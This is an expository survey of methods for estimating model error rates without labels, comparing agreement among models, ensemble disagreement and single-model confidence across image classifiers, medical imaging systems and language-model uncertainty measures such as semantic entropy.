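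Sometimes an impossible result, such as a negative error rate, shows that the assumption of independent errors has failed. Putting the three arithmetic graders' agreement rates into the simpler formula gives error rates of 42% for Claude Haiku, 70% for Mistral Large and −12% for GPT-4 Turbo. The real rates were 40%, 75% and 17%. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also treat an irrational number as a warning, since real error rates on a finite test are ratios of whole numbers. That seems too strict to be useful, because chance alone will almost always make errors on a finite test slightly dependent.

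### Estimating the answers and the error rates together

The standard statistical method is older. In 1979 Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate the error rates of doctors without knowing the right answers for their patients. Their model gives each doctor a table of probabilities, one for each combination of true answer and given answer, and assumes that doctors err independently once the true answer is fixed. The calculation goes back and forth between the answers and the tables:

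1. Guess the answer to each case, for example from the vote shares.
2. Treat these guesses as the key and calculate each doctor's table.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to doctors with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

When both kinds of error are equally likely, a voter's weight in step 3 is the logarithm of its odds of being right. A voter that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one 90% voter outweighs five 60% voters combined.

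Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, applied a simplified version to nine small language models and 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. They estimated one reliability per model instead of a full table, which would need 12 numbers for four options. They also assumed that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers under consideration.

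With three or more options, this second assumption removes the mirror-image solution. If there are three options, two models that are always wrong agree only half the time, while two that are always right always agree. Rozza and colleagues prove that the reliabilities are then identifiable from agreement alone, even if the models are worse than chance, provided that errors are independent and at least three models differ from random guessing.

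The estimated reliabilities worked well as voting weights. Combining the models' answer distributions with equal weights gave 71.4% accuracy, and weighting them by the estimates raised this to 76.9%. Weights based on labelled questions gave 76.2%, which isn't significantly different from 76.9% once the uncertainty from refitting is included. The best single model scored 75.0%. Most of the gain over that model came from 120 school maths problems, where it was weak.

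Models can be weighted well without accurate estimates of their error rates, because good weights depend mainly on which models are better and by roughly how much. The method's average confidence in its chosen answers was 99.1%, but only 76.9% of them were right. Rozza and colleagues found that the models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent, which probably explains part of this overconfidence. But accounting for shared errors in the researchers' own model slightly lowered its accuracy.

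### Adding logical constraints between labels

Known relationships between labels can supply some of the missing evidence. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, worked with NELL, a system whose classifiers sort noun phrases into categories. Some categories exclude each other, such as "city" and "animal", and some contain others, as "animal" contains "bird". If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong, even though each tests for a different category.

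The method writes these facts as rules:

- If a classifier puts a phrase in a category and isn't making an error, the phrase belongs there.
- If the classifier is making an error, the phrase doesn't belong there.
- If a phrase belongs to one category, a classifier that puts it in an excluded category is making an error.
- If a phrase belongs to a narrow category, a classifier that leaves it out of the broader one is making an error.

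A program then looks for the answers and error rates that break the rules least. A rule can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1, which keeps the search fast enough to handle more than half a million phrases.

Constraints can also rule out the mirror-image solution, in which every answer is reversed. Suppose seven categories are mutually exclusive and the classifiers put "Paris" only in "city". Reversing their answers would put Paris in all six other categories, which the constraints forbid. When the constraints don't rule out the reversal, the method assumes that most classifiers are better than chance.

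The table shows how far the estimated error rates of six classifiers were from the real ones, summed over the classifiers and averaged over the categories.

| Method | 7 exclusive categories | 11 related categories |
|---|---|---|
| Logical constraints | 0.152 | 0.180 |
| Best Bayesian method from 2016 | 0.229 | 0.291 |
| Majority vote treated as the key | 0.238 | 0.303 |
| Agreement rates (2014) | 0.260 | 0.350 |

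The study describes these figures as both a mean and a sum. They are probably sums, because the corresponding measure for rankings reaches 12, and the mean difference between two rankings of six classifiers can't exceed 3. If so, the new method's estimates were off by about 2.5 and 3 percentage points per classifier, compared with 4 and 5 for the majority vote.

The 2014 method did worse than treating the majority vote as the answer key. On similar data without constraints, the new method still gave the best estimates, but its lead over the majority vote was small in absolute terms (0.0037 against 0.0047). Platanios and colleagues therefore seem right to credit the constraints with much of the improvement.

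### Treating the consensus as the key

The simplest estimate uses the majority answer as the key, and it can be very accurate. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models on eye-test charts, asking which way each symbol points. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode, agreement with the consensus correlated with real accuracy at 0.998. One GPT setting agreed with the consensus on 97.2% of symbols and was right on 97.0%, while one Gemini setting agreed on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%.

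This worked because the most common answer was usually correct. On one chart every symbol pointed right, and the models shared a tendency to answer "right", so their consensus was correct for the wrong reason. The same tendency could make the consensus wrong on a chart whose symbols pointed in other directions.

In *NepPlural* (2026), language models agreed with one another even though their most common answer was often wrong. They had to assign a persona, such as "Pro-Migration", to each comment in Nepali discussions of migration, and they assigned personas to comments that human annotators thought expressed none. On comments where both human annotators had chosen a persona, the models' labels scored between 0.83 and 0.88 out of 1, so the models could recognise personas well enough. They all made the same error because they were instructed to always choose a persona. Their agreement would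 never have revealed this error, but allowing them to abstain removed most of it.

### Why two training runs disagree about as often as they err

Retraining a network with a new random seed is an easy way to get a second model. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two such models often disagree at nearly the same rate as they err, even though their shared training data might be expected to make them disagree far less. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the same result a year earlier for networks trained on separate datasets.

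The table gives averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| What differed between runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

The rate at which two models disagree need not equal their error rate. Two models that each mislabel 34% of images could disagree on anything from 0% to 68% of them. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated, meaning that when a share q of the runs gives an image a certain label, that label is right for a share q of such images.

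In a two-class example, suppose 80% of runs label each picture in a group "truck" and 20% label it "bus". Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the pictures are trucks, which 20% of runs get wrong, and 20% are buses, which 80% of runs get wrong. The average error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The two rates match in the same way for groups with any other split, so they also match overall.

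If only 60% of the pictures were trucks, the disagreement rate would still be 32%, but the error rate would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%. When the runs are collectively overconfident, their disagreement rate underestimates their error rate.

The disagreement rate equals the error rate over groups of inputs, but not for each input. On many images, runs disagree either more or less often than they err, and these differences cancel out in the total. Disagreement can therefore estimate the overall error rate accurately without accurately flagging individual errors.

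The result also conflicts with the independence formula. In a two-class task, two models with the same error rate disagree as often as each model errs only if they share half their errors. If two such models disagree on 10% of inputs, the equality gives an error rate of 10%, while independence gives 5.3%. Both estimates fit the same unlabelled data, so choosing between them requires knowing how the models' errors overlap.

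### The objection that the argument is circular

Checking calibration requires labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the method circular, because anyone with enough labels to confirm calibration could use them to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think calibration is a reasonable assumption on data like the training data.

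Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, even on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. It was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest where disagreement is high, which is where an estimate matters most.

The gap between the error rate and the disagreement rate levelled off instead of growing with the calibration error, so the relationship between the two rates is more stable in practice than the theory can explain. It could still fail on new data without warning.

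Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem applies to a single network. The network gives each label a probability, and its disagreement rate is how often two labels drawn at random from those probabilities differ. If the network is calibrated in the same sense, this rate equals the error rate of labels drawn from its probabilities. Disagreement between training runs is then just one way to measure the whole ensemble's uncertainty, and its advantage over a single network's probabilities depends on the ensemble being better calibrated.

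### Predicting accuracy when the data change

A model's accuracy usually drops on data from a new source, such as another hospital or another camera. Earlier work had found that for many such changes, if you plot different models' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the old data, the points lie close to a straight line. Finding that line requires labels for the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree often lie on nearly the same line, and these rates can be measured without new labels.

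The simplest version of their method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the old data and on the new data.
2. Convert these rates with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and fit a straight line through them.
3. Convert each model's accuracy on the old data in the same way, apply the line, and convert the result back.

On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a model with 95% accuracy on clear images, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. The line maps this to 1.19, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 88.3% on foggy images. The line through the real accuracies gives 87.4%, so the two differ by less than a percentage point.

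A more elaborate version also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new data, and needs at least three models. The table shows its average error in percentage points. The confidence method picks a threshold on the old data so that the share of outputs with confidence below it equals the error rate, then measures the share below it on the new data. Plain disagreement uses the disagreement rate as its estimate of the error rate.

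| New data | Agreement line | Confidence threshold | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs) | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 (cancer tissue) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

Plain disagreement was off by 5 to 9 points on these datasets, so the equality Jiang and colleagues found isn't reliable after a change of data. The agreement line was much better, but on four of the six datasets it was either worse than a single model's confidence or only slightly better. On the wildlife images, the models' average confidence was off by 4.5 points, which beat all three methods in the table.

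Baek and colleagues argue that the main advantage of their method is a built-in check, because anyone can see without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line. On the tissue and wildlife images they didn't, and the predictions were poor. The check can still miss errors. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement rates fitted a line almost perfectly, but its slope was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for accuracy, and the predictions were off by 3.9 points. For other kinds of classifier, such as random forests and linear models, the agreement and accuracy lines generally don't match at all.

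Checkpoints of a single network can be used instead of independently trained models. Those saved every few epochs during training were enough to predict the network's accuracy to within 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

Sometimes we only need to know whether a model has got worse. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) draw many variants of one network's final layer and record the largest disagreement between any variant and the network's main prediction. They repeat this on many batches of old data to learn the normal range, and raise an alarm if the largest disagreement on a new batch is above that range.

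With batches of 50 inputs, the method detected 69% of harmful changes in heart-disease data, 74% on CIFAR-10.1 and 99% on tissue images. A monitor based on an ordinary ensemble detected 64%, 68% and 82%. Another disagreement method, Detectron, did better on the first two, with 82% and 83%, but slightly worse on the third, with 96%. The new method's results are also somewhat inflated, because Nguyen and colleagues averaged only the runs that kept false alarms below the chosen limit. In hospital records covering several years, the patients' data changed but the model's accuracy hardly fell, and the new method correctly raised no alarms. Methods that measure changes in the inputs raised frequent alarms over the same period.

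## Disagreement compared with confidence in classifiers

An alarm about a whole batch of data shows that a model has got worse, but not which of its outputs to check. The main alternative to disagreement for choosing those outputs is the classifier's own confidence, which needs no extra models.

### A fair test of two scores

A fair test keeps the classifier's labels fixed, changes only the score used to rank them, and counts the errors found within a review budget. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 pictures, and a person has time to check 100. If the 100 pictures with the highest entropy include 30 of the errors and the 100 with the most disagreement include 20, checking by entropy finds 60% of the errors and checking by disagreement finds 40%. Checking 100 random pictures would find about 10%.

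Many studies report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate on the accepted outputs, averaged over every level of coverage. Lower is better, and a random ranking has an AURC about equal to the classifier's error rate. The AURC also improves when the classifier becomes more accurate, so it compares rankings alone only if the predicted labels are the same.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) explains that AUROC can mislead when a method for scoring confidence also changes the classifier, and so changes which predictions count as errors. If the change makes the classifier less accurate, it may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises the AUROC. The opposite happened with ConfidNet, an error predictor. Its original study reported a higher AUROC for ConfidNet than for a rival method on CIFAR-10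 and CIFAR-100, but the rival had also made the classifier more accurate, and it did better by AURC on both datasets.

### Confidence from one model and from an average

The simplest single-model baseline is the highest class probability, and another is entropy. With two classes they rank outputs identically, because entropy falls as the higher probability rises from 0.5 to 1. With more classes the rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum but entropies of 1 and 1.5 bits. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, the two scores performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10, and the highest class probability performed better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

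A third baseline is a trained error predictor, such as ConfidNet. ConfidNet is an extra part of the network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. Like learned error rules, it needs labelled examples, but it doesn't need a second classifier.

Rounding can make confidence baselines look worse than they are. Computers often store probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds values very close to 1 to exactly 1 and erases the ranking among them. For one accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, Jaeger and colleagues found that switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC of the highest class probability from 0.86 to 0.95. An ensemble could appear to detect errors better than the 32-bit baseline only because of rounding.

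Computing the confidence of an averaged ensemble takes as many model runs as computing disagreement, so it is not a single-model baseline. If this confidence detects errors better than disagreement does, the extra models may still be useful, but the benefit comes from averaging their probabilities.

### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

The entropy of an ensemble's mean prediction already contains a measure of disagreement. Let pₘ(k) be the probability that model m gives to label k, and p̄(k) the mean over M models. Since p̄ is an average,

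H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄(k) log p̄(k) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log p̄(k)

Replacing log p̄(k) with log pₘ(k) − log(pₘ(k)/p̄(k)) splits this into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log(pₘ(k)/p̄(k))

The first part is the members' average entropy, which measures how uncertain their individual predictions are. The second is their disagreement, which measures how far their probabilities are from the mean. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. This disagreement is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence or mutual information.

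Suppose models A and B choose between "truck" and "bus" for three pictures:

| A's "truck" | B's "truck" | Entropy of the mean | Average member doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 bits | 0.73 bits | 0.15 bits |

In the first two rows, the mean probability is 0.5, so the averaged ensemble favors neither label. Both pictures rank as most suspect by entropy, but the first ranks as least suspect by disagreement, even though its label may be no better than a random guess. Ranking by disagreement alone therefore misses errors on pictures for which every model gives a probability near 0.5.

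This doesn't prove that entropy is always better. If the models' own doubts are misleading, adding them to disagreement can make the ranking worse.

### Why more members can make disagreement less useful

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, studied this question with a mathematical model of an ensemble. Their motivation was screening videos for deepfakes, where people can check only a small share of a detector's decisions. Each case is either real or fake, and member m gives it the logit

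aₘ = ±μ + u + εₘ

The sign of μ depends on the correct label. The term u is ambiguity shared by all members, with variance s², and εₘ is noise private to member m. Each case is either ordinary or shifted. The private noise has variance τ₀² in ordinary cases and a larger variance τ₁² in shifted ones, so scattered logits suggest that a case is shifted.

Knowing this helps less as the ensemble grows, because averaging cancels the private noise. The mean logit has variance s² + τ²/M, where τ² is the variance of the private noise in the relevant regime. With enough members, only the shared ambiguity matters, and it is the same in both regimes.

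If μ = 1, s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3, τ₁ = 0.9 and the mean logit is 0.5, a three-member ensemble's label is wrong 2.7% of the time in the ordinary regime and 12.8% in the shifted one. With 30 members, the rates are 1.9% and 2.6%. The larger ensemble identifies the regime much more reliably, but its error rate differs little between the two regimes.

Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, at any given mean logit, knowing the scatter can change the estimated error probability by at most

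0.23 × (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²)

In the example, the limit is 22 percentage points for three members and 2.2 points for 30. The extra information in disagreement therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/M, where M is the number of members.

They also simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members, with τ₁ between one and six times τ₀. These ensembles averaged probabilities, whereas the proof concerns ensembles that average logits. When 10% of predictions were reviewed, disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than the entropy of the mean across all 40 settings. Even a score derived from the mathematical model's equations gained at most 3.7 points over entropy. A score fitted to combine entropy with the scatter of the logits gained little and was sometimes worse than entropy.

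These data are synthetic, and all the members share one error model. The members are equally accurate, face the same ambiguity and differ only by random noise that averaging removes. Separately trained networks may fail on different inputs. For example, one may miss trucks in fog and another may miss them at night. The error model also keeps the shared ambiguity unchanged in the shifted regime, although unfamiliar data could well increase it.

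The result applies to checking the ensemble's own answer. If the answer comes from one member instead, averaging doesn't remove that member's private noise, so comparing its answer with the others' can remain useful however many models there are. The simulations also aren't a reason to drop the extra models, because the entropy score that beat disagreement used all of them.

### Fixed-label tests on real images

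Confidence also ranked labels better than disagreement in a medical study on real data, though the gap was smaller. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five copies of a network with different random seeds to classify nodules as benign or malignant. The ensemble had an error rate of about 11% in cross-validation on 5,000 images. Ranking its labels by disagreement gave an AURC of 0.045, while ranking them by the ensemble's highest class probability gave 0.031.

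Single networks had an average AURC of 0.032 when their predictions were ranked by each network's confidence. Averaging five networks was therefore only slightly better than using one, and ranking by their disagreement was clearly worse. The single networks' labels differed somewhat from the ensemble's, so this second comparison doesn't hold the labels strictly fixed. Running all five networks took about 45 milliseconds per image on one graphics card, so compute was not a serious obstacle.

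Sadib and colleagues also tested a system that used these scores to suggest a biopsy, suggest no biopsy, or send the image to a radiologist. With disagreement as the score, the system suggested no biopsy for 14 of 3,574 malignant images. With the highest class probability as the score, it did so for about five, based on the reported rate. Radiologists would have reviewed a little under a third of the images with either score. These counts are too small to show which score is safer, but they give no reason to prefer disagreement.

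In a broader comparison, Jaeger and colleagues ran one network 50 times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it, and scored the mean prediction by both its confidence and the disagreement between runs. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for some of their tests with convolutional networks.

| Test images | One run's confidence | Mean confidence of 50 runs | Disagreement of 50 runs | ConfidNet |
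|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100 with blur, noise and other corruptions | 289 | 269 | 282 | 290 |
| Cancer tissue | 10.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancer tissue from another hospital | 143 | 151 | 164 | 132 |
| Wildlife photographs | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 143 |
| Wildlife photographs with a data shift | 69.5 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 144 |

The two middle columns rank the same labels by mean confidence and by disagreement, and mean confidence did better in every row. Disagreement did slightly better, however, in some tests on images of classes the network had never learned. ConfidNet was best on the tissue data but by far the worst on the wildlife data, which supports the study's conclusion that no method reliably beat simple confidence across kinds of data.

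Dropout runs share one set of trained weights, so they are a poor substitute for independently trained models. The table shows more about how to use several predictions than about how much separate training helps.

Predictions on altered copies of an image follow the same pattern. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), a score measuring the consistency of one model's decisions across the copies beat its highest class probability in only 3 of 42 runs on CIFAR-10. Averaging the model's confidence over the copies made better use of the extra predictions, raising the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939.

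### Disagreement on unfamiliar data

A common argument for ensembles is that separately trained models agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrain them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with ensembles of five networks that shared an architecture, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The test data that differed from the training data included new photographs and artificially corrupted images.

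Both disagreement and the members' average uncertainty increased on the shifted data. When Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and shifted data, and any difference was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. In these ensembles, disagreement therefore added little information about unfamiliar data beyond the members' own uncertainty.

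The way researchers measure disagreement also matters. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, compared all 171 pairs of 19 image classifiers on CIFAR images with 18 kinds of corruption. One of their measures was the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two models' probabilities. They tested how well each score separated corrupted images from clean ones:

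| Score | CIFAR-10, strongest corruption | CIFAR-100, strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|
| One model's highest class probability | 0.829 | 0.775 |
| Disagreement on labels | 0.795 | 0.772 |
| Disagreement on probabilities (Hellinger) | 0.835 | 0.796 |

The figures are AUROCs for detecting corruption. Disagreement on labels was worse than one model's confidence on both collections, while disagreement on probabilities was slightly better but required running two models. The test doesn't measure error detection. A classifier can be right about a blurred picture and wrong about a clear one, so a method that detects blur well may still detect errors poorly.

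In the thyroid study, disagreement clearly increased on images from another collection, but filtering by it did not keep errors within the intended limit. When Sadib and colleagues applied their ensemble to 614 of these images, its accuracy fell from 89% to 67%. Only 20.5% of the images passed a disagreement threshold meant to pass half. They had designed the biopsy suggestions to be wrong at most 5% of the time, but 22 of the 94 images that passed and received one were benign, an error rate of 23%.

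The best evidence for disagreement comes from vibration recordings of machine bearings. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, boosted decision trees and a logistic regression on recordings from machines running at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute, then tested them at 1,000. The ensemble was right only 41% of the time, below the 50% it would have scored by always giving the most common label.

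Among low-entropy outputs, 64% were wrong when the three models' labels differed, compared with 28% when they matched. Disagreement could therefore be used to detect many errors that entropy alone would have missed. However, the logistic regression's confidence gave a better AURC than any ensemble-based score. Some of that advantage may come from the logistic regression's higher accuracy (58%), since AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

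In a second test, Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues combined a model that used the timing of the vibrations with one that used their frequencies. Ranking by disagreement between the two gave an AURC of 0.29, compared with 0.36 for the combined model's entropy. By the entropy split, disagreement alone can rank better than total entropy only if including the members' average entropy makes the ranking worse. This can happen when models are confidently wrong on unfamiliar data and the two methods fail on different recordings.

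The bearing evidence is limited because all of these recordings are overlapping segments cut from just 12 files. Disagreement also did better than confidence in a harder version of the second test, with an AURC of 0.54 against 0.73, but a system that scores 0.54 is wrong on more than half of the outputs it accepts.

### Several models or one larger model

Someone with enough compute to run several networks could run one larger network instead. Abe and colleagues compared four small ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network. Both had the same Brier score, which measures squared error in the probabilities, on CIFAR-10 and on a newer set of similar photographs. Both also improved on a single small network for many of the same images, with correlations of 0.81 on the original images and 0.76 on the new ones.

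Mixing architectures didn't change the overall conclusion. Ensembles of four different networks with similar accuracy lost about as much performance on shifted data as a single network that did equally well on the original data. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a convenient way to improve accuracy, because training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. However, their experiments measured the quality of probabilities, not how many errors a reviewer would catch with a fixed amount of checking.

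An ensemble's mean confidence can rank errors better than the confidence of a single member. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far different scores fell short of a perfect ranking, which would put every correct output ahead of every wrong one. In tests of three network architectures on CIFAR-100, ensembles of five networks came closest. Temperature scaling made the probabilities more realistic but hardly improved the ranking. With two classes it can't change the ranking at all, because dividing every logit by the same number keeps the outputs in the same order.

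An ensemble does not always detect errors better than a single model. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about medical images. Entropy from a single run detected errors with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the ensemble's score. At a 5% error rate, the single model could answer 88.5% of the questions and the ensemble only 23.8%. A gap that large suggests that the ensemble's answers were also less accurate, so its worse ranking of answers by uncertainty probably explains only part of the gap.

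*Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia, 2023) strengthens the case for ensembles by reducing the computation they need. Suppose a reviewer will check the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. A second network is very unlikely to change the decision for an image whose confidence is far above or below the cut-off, so Xia's method runs the first network on every image and the others only on images near the cut-off. If a fifth of the images need a second network, the average is 1.2 runs per image instead of 2.

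On ImageNet-scale data, these cascades gave better uncertainty estimates than larger single networks using the same compute. Xia also found that ensembles improved results on unfamiliar data more reliably than larger networks did. This partly conflicts with Abe and colleagues' findings, but the studies compare different things. A single network may be able to match an ensemble's performance but need more computation to do so.

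### Checking a deployed system from outside

If a commercial product returns an answer without a confidence score, comparing the answer with other models' answers may be the only automatic check available.

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, proposed using disagreement between models to detect errors in systems that make life-critical decisions. They first demonstrated this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with the network ResNet-50 as the system under review and VGG-16 as the second opinion. The two networks gave different labels for 23.3% of the photographs. ResNet-50 was wrong on 62.4% of these, which accounted for 57.6% of all its errors. If a person corrected every error among these photographs, ResNet-50's error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%. Averaging the two networks' outputs without human help lowered it only to 24.4%.

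Checking the same number of photographs at random would have lowered the error rate to 19.3%, so disagreement was a useful signal. A perfect ranking could have caught 92% of the errors with as many checks. Because the experiment treated ResNet as a black box, it compared disagreement only with random checking, not with ResNet's own confidence, which would have needed no second network.

Fridman and colleagues then applied the idea to Tesla's Autopilot, which at the time used a vision system from the company Mobileye. A second network computed a steering angle from its own camera's images, and the system alerted the driver when the two angles differed too much. This method predicted 90.4% of the Autopilot disengagements that occurred in situations human annotators considered difficult. That figure is a recall rate, so frequent alerts could also make it high.

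The second network was not fully independent either, because it learned from recordings of cars steering with Autopilot engaged. It may have learned some of Autopilot's mistakes, and disagreement can't reveal mistakes that both systems make.

A more recent system checks software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five networks with different architectures on up to 18,370 scans. They compared the networks' yes-or-no answers with those of a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The test set had 2,919 scans:

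| | All five networks agree with the product | At least one differs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product is wrong | 138 | 454 | 592 |
| Product is right | 1,479 | 848 | 2,327 |
| Total | 1,617 | 1,302 | 2,919 |

Flagging every scan with any disagreement would catch 77% of the product's errors, but a radiologist would have to check 45% of the scans, and only 35% of the flags would be correct. The monitor and the product failed together on 138 scans. Fang and colleagues emphasise that this is only about 4% of all scans, but it is 23% of the product's errors, which is the more relevant figure for an error detector. Most of these scans showed either very slight bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding.

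Error detection generally improved as the number of networks rose from one to four, and adding a fifth helped less. The benefit of more training data levelled off after about 10,000 scans. Someone building a similar monitor could also test the five networks' mean confidence as an alternative score, because it requires no access to the product.

In practice, Fang and colleagues used stricter conditions for a warning. If the product reported bleeding, the monitor issued a warning when at most two of the five networks agreed. If the product reported no bleeding, it issued a warning only when all five disagreed. They chose these thresholds after examining the product's accuracy at each level of agreement, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

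The value of a warning depended heavily on how common bleeding was. When 5% of patients had it, correcting the flagged errors among the product's positive results would raise their accuracy by a relative 38%, with false alarms on 0.14% of cases. The product's negative results were already 98% accurate. Warnings about them could raise accuracy by 0.41% but produced false alarms on 1.4% of cases, or three or four for every error found.

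## Disagreement compared with one language model's own uncertainty

A classifier's confidence is a single probability for its chosen label. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with its own probability, so there are several ways to measure its uncertainty about the whole answer.

### Single-model baselines for text

Token entropy is the baseline that needs the least computation. Before writing each token, the model has a probability distribution over all possible tokens, and the score is the average entropy of these distributions across the answer. The score can be high just because the same answer can be worded in several ways. For example, a model may give nearly all its probability to answers that name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but split that probability between answers starting with "Canberra" and answers starting with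 "The capital".

Another baseline, P(True), is the probability that the model replies "true" when shown the question and its own answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. If the probabilities aren't available, a program can prompt the model for a confidence from 0 to 100 instead.

Self-consistency can detect errors as well as choose answers. If the most common answer has a small share of the samples, it is more likely to be wrong. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, also takes account of how the other answers are spread:

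1. Sample the model several times, often ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, according to a smaller model trained to recognise implication.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

If six of ten answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If the other four all mean Sydney, it falls to 0.97 bits, although the most common answer has a 60% share in both cases.

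More sophisticated analysis of the same samples probably can't improve error detection much. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors from whether each sampled answer implies each of the others. The best existing scores, which need no such training, had nearly as high an AUROC as the network.

### Errors that every sample repeats

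If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when the model gives the same correct answer every time. No entropy threshold can separate the two cases, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

Even when a model's answers vary, they may vary too little to expose an error. Xue and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It answered Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker model, answered Chris Rea all ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference in meaning was 0.18 among Llama's answers but 0.92 between Llama's answers and Mixtral's.

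In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common repeated errors are. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the wrong answer the model gave with randomness turned off. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

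Tan and colleagues then tested error detectors on the two kinds of error separately, with equal numbers of each. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions. The probes here are small neural networks trained to predict errors from a model's activations.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
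| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

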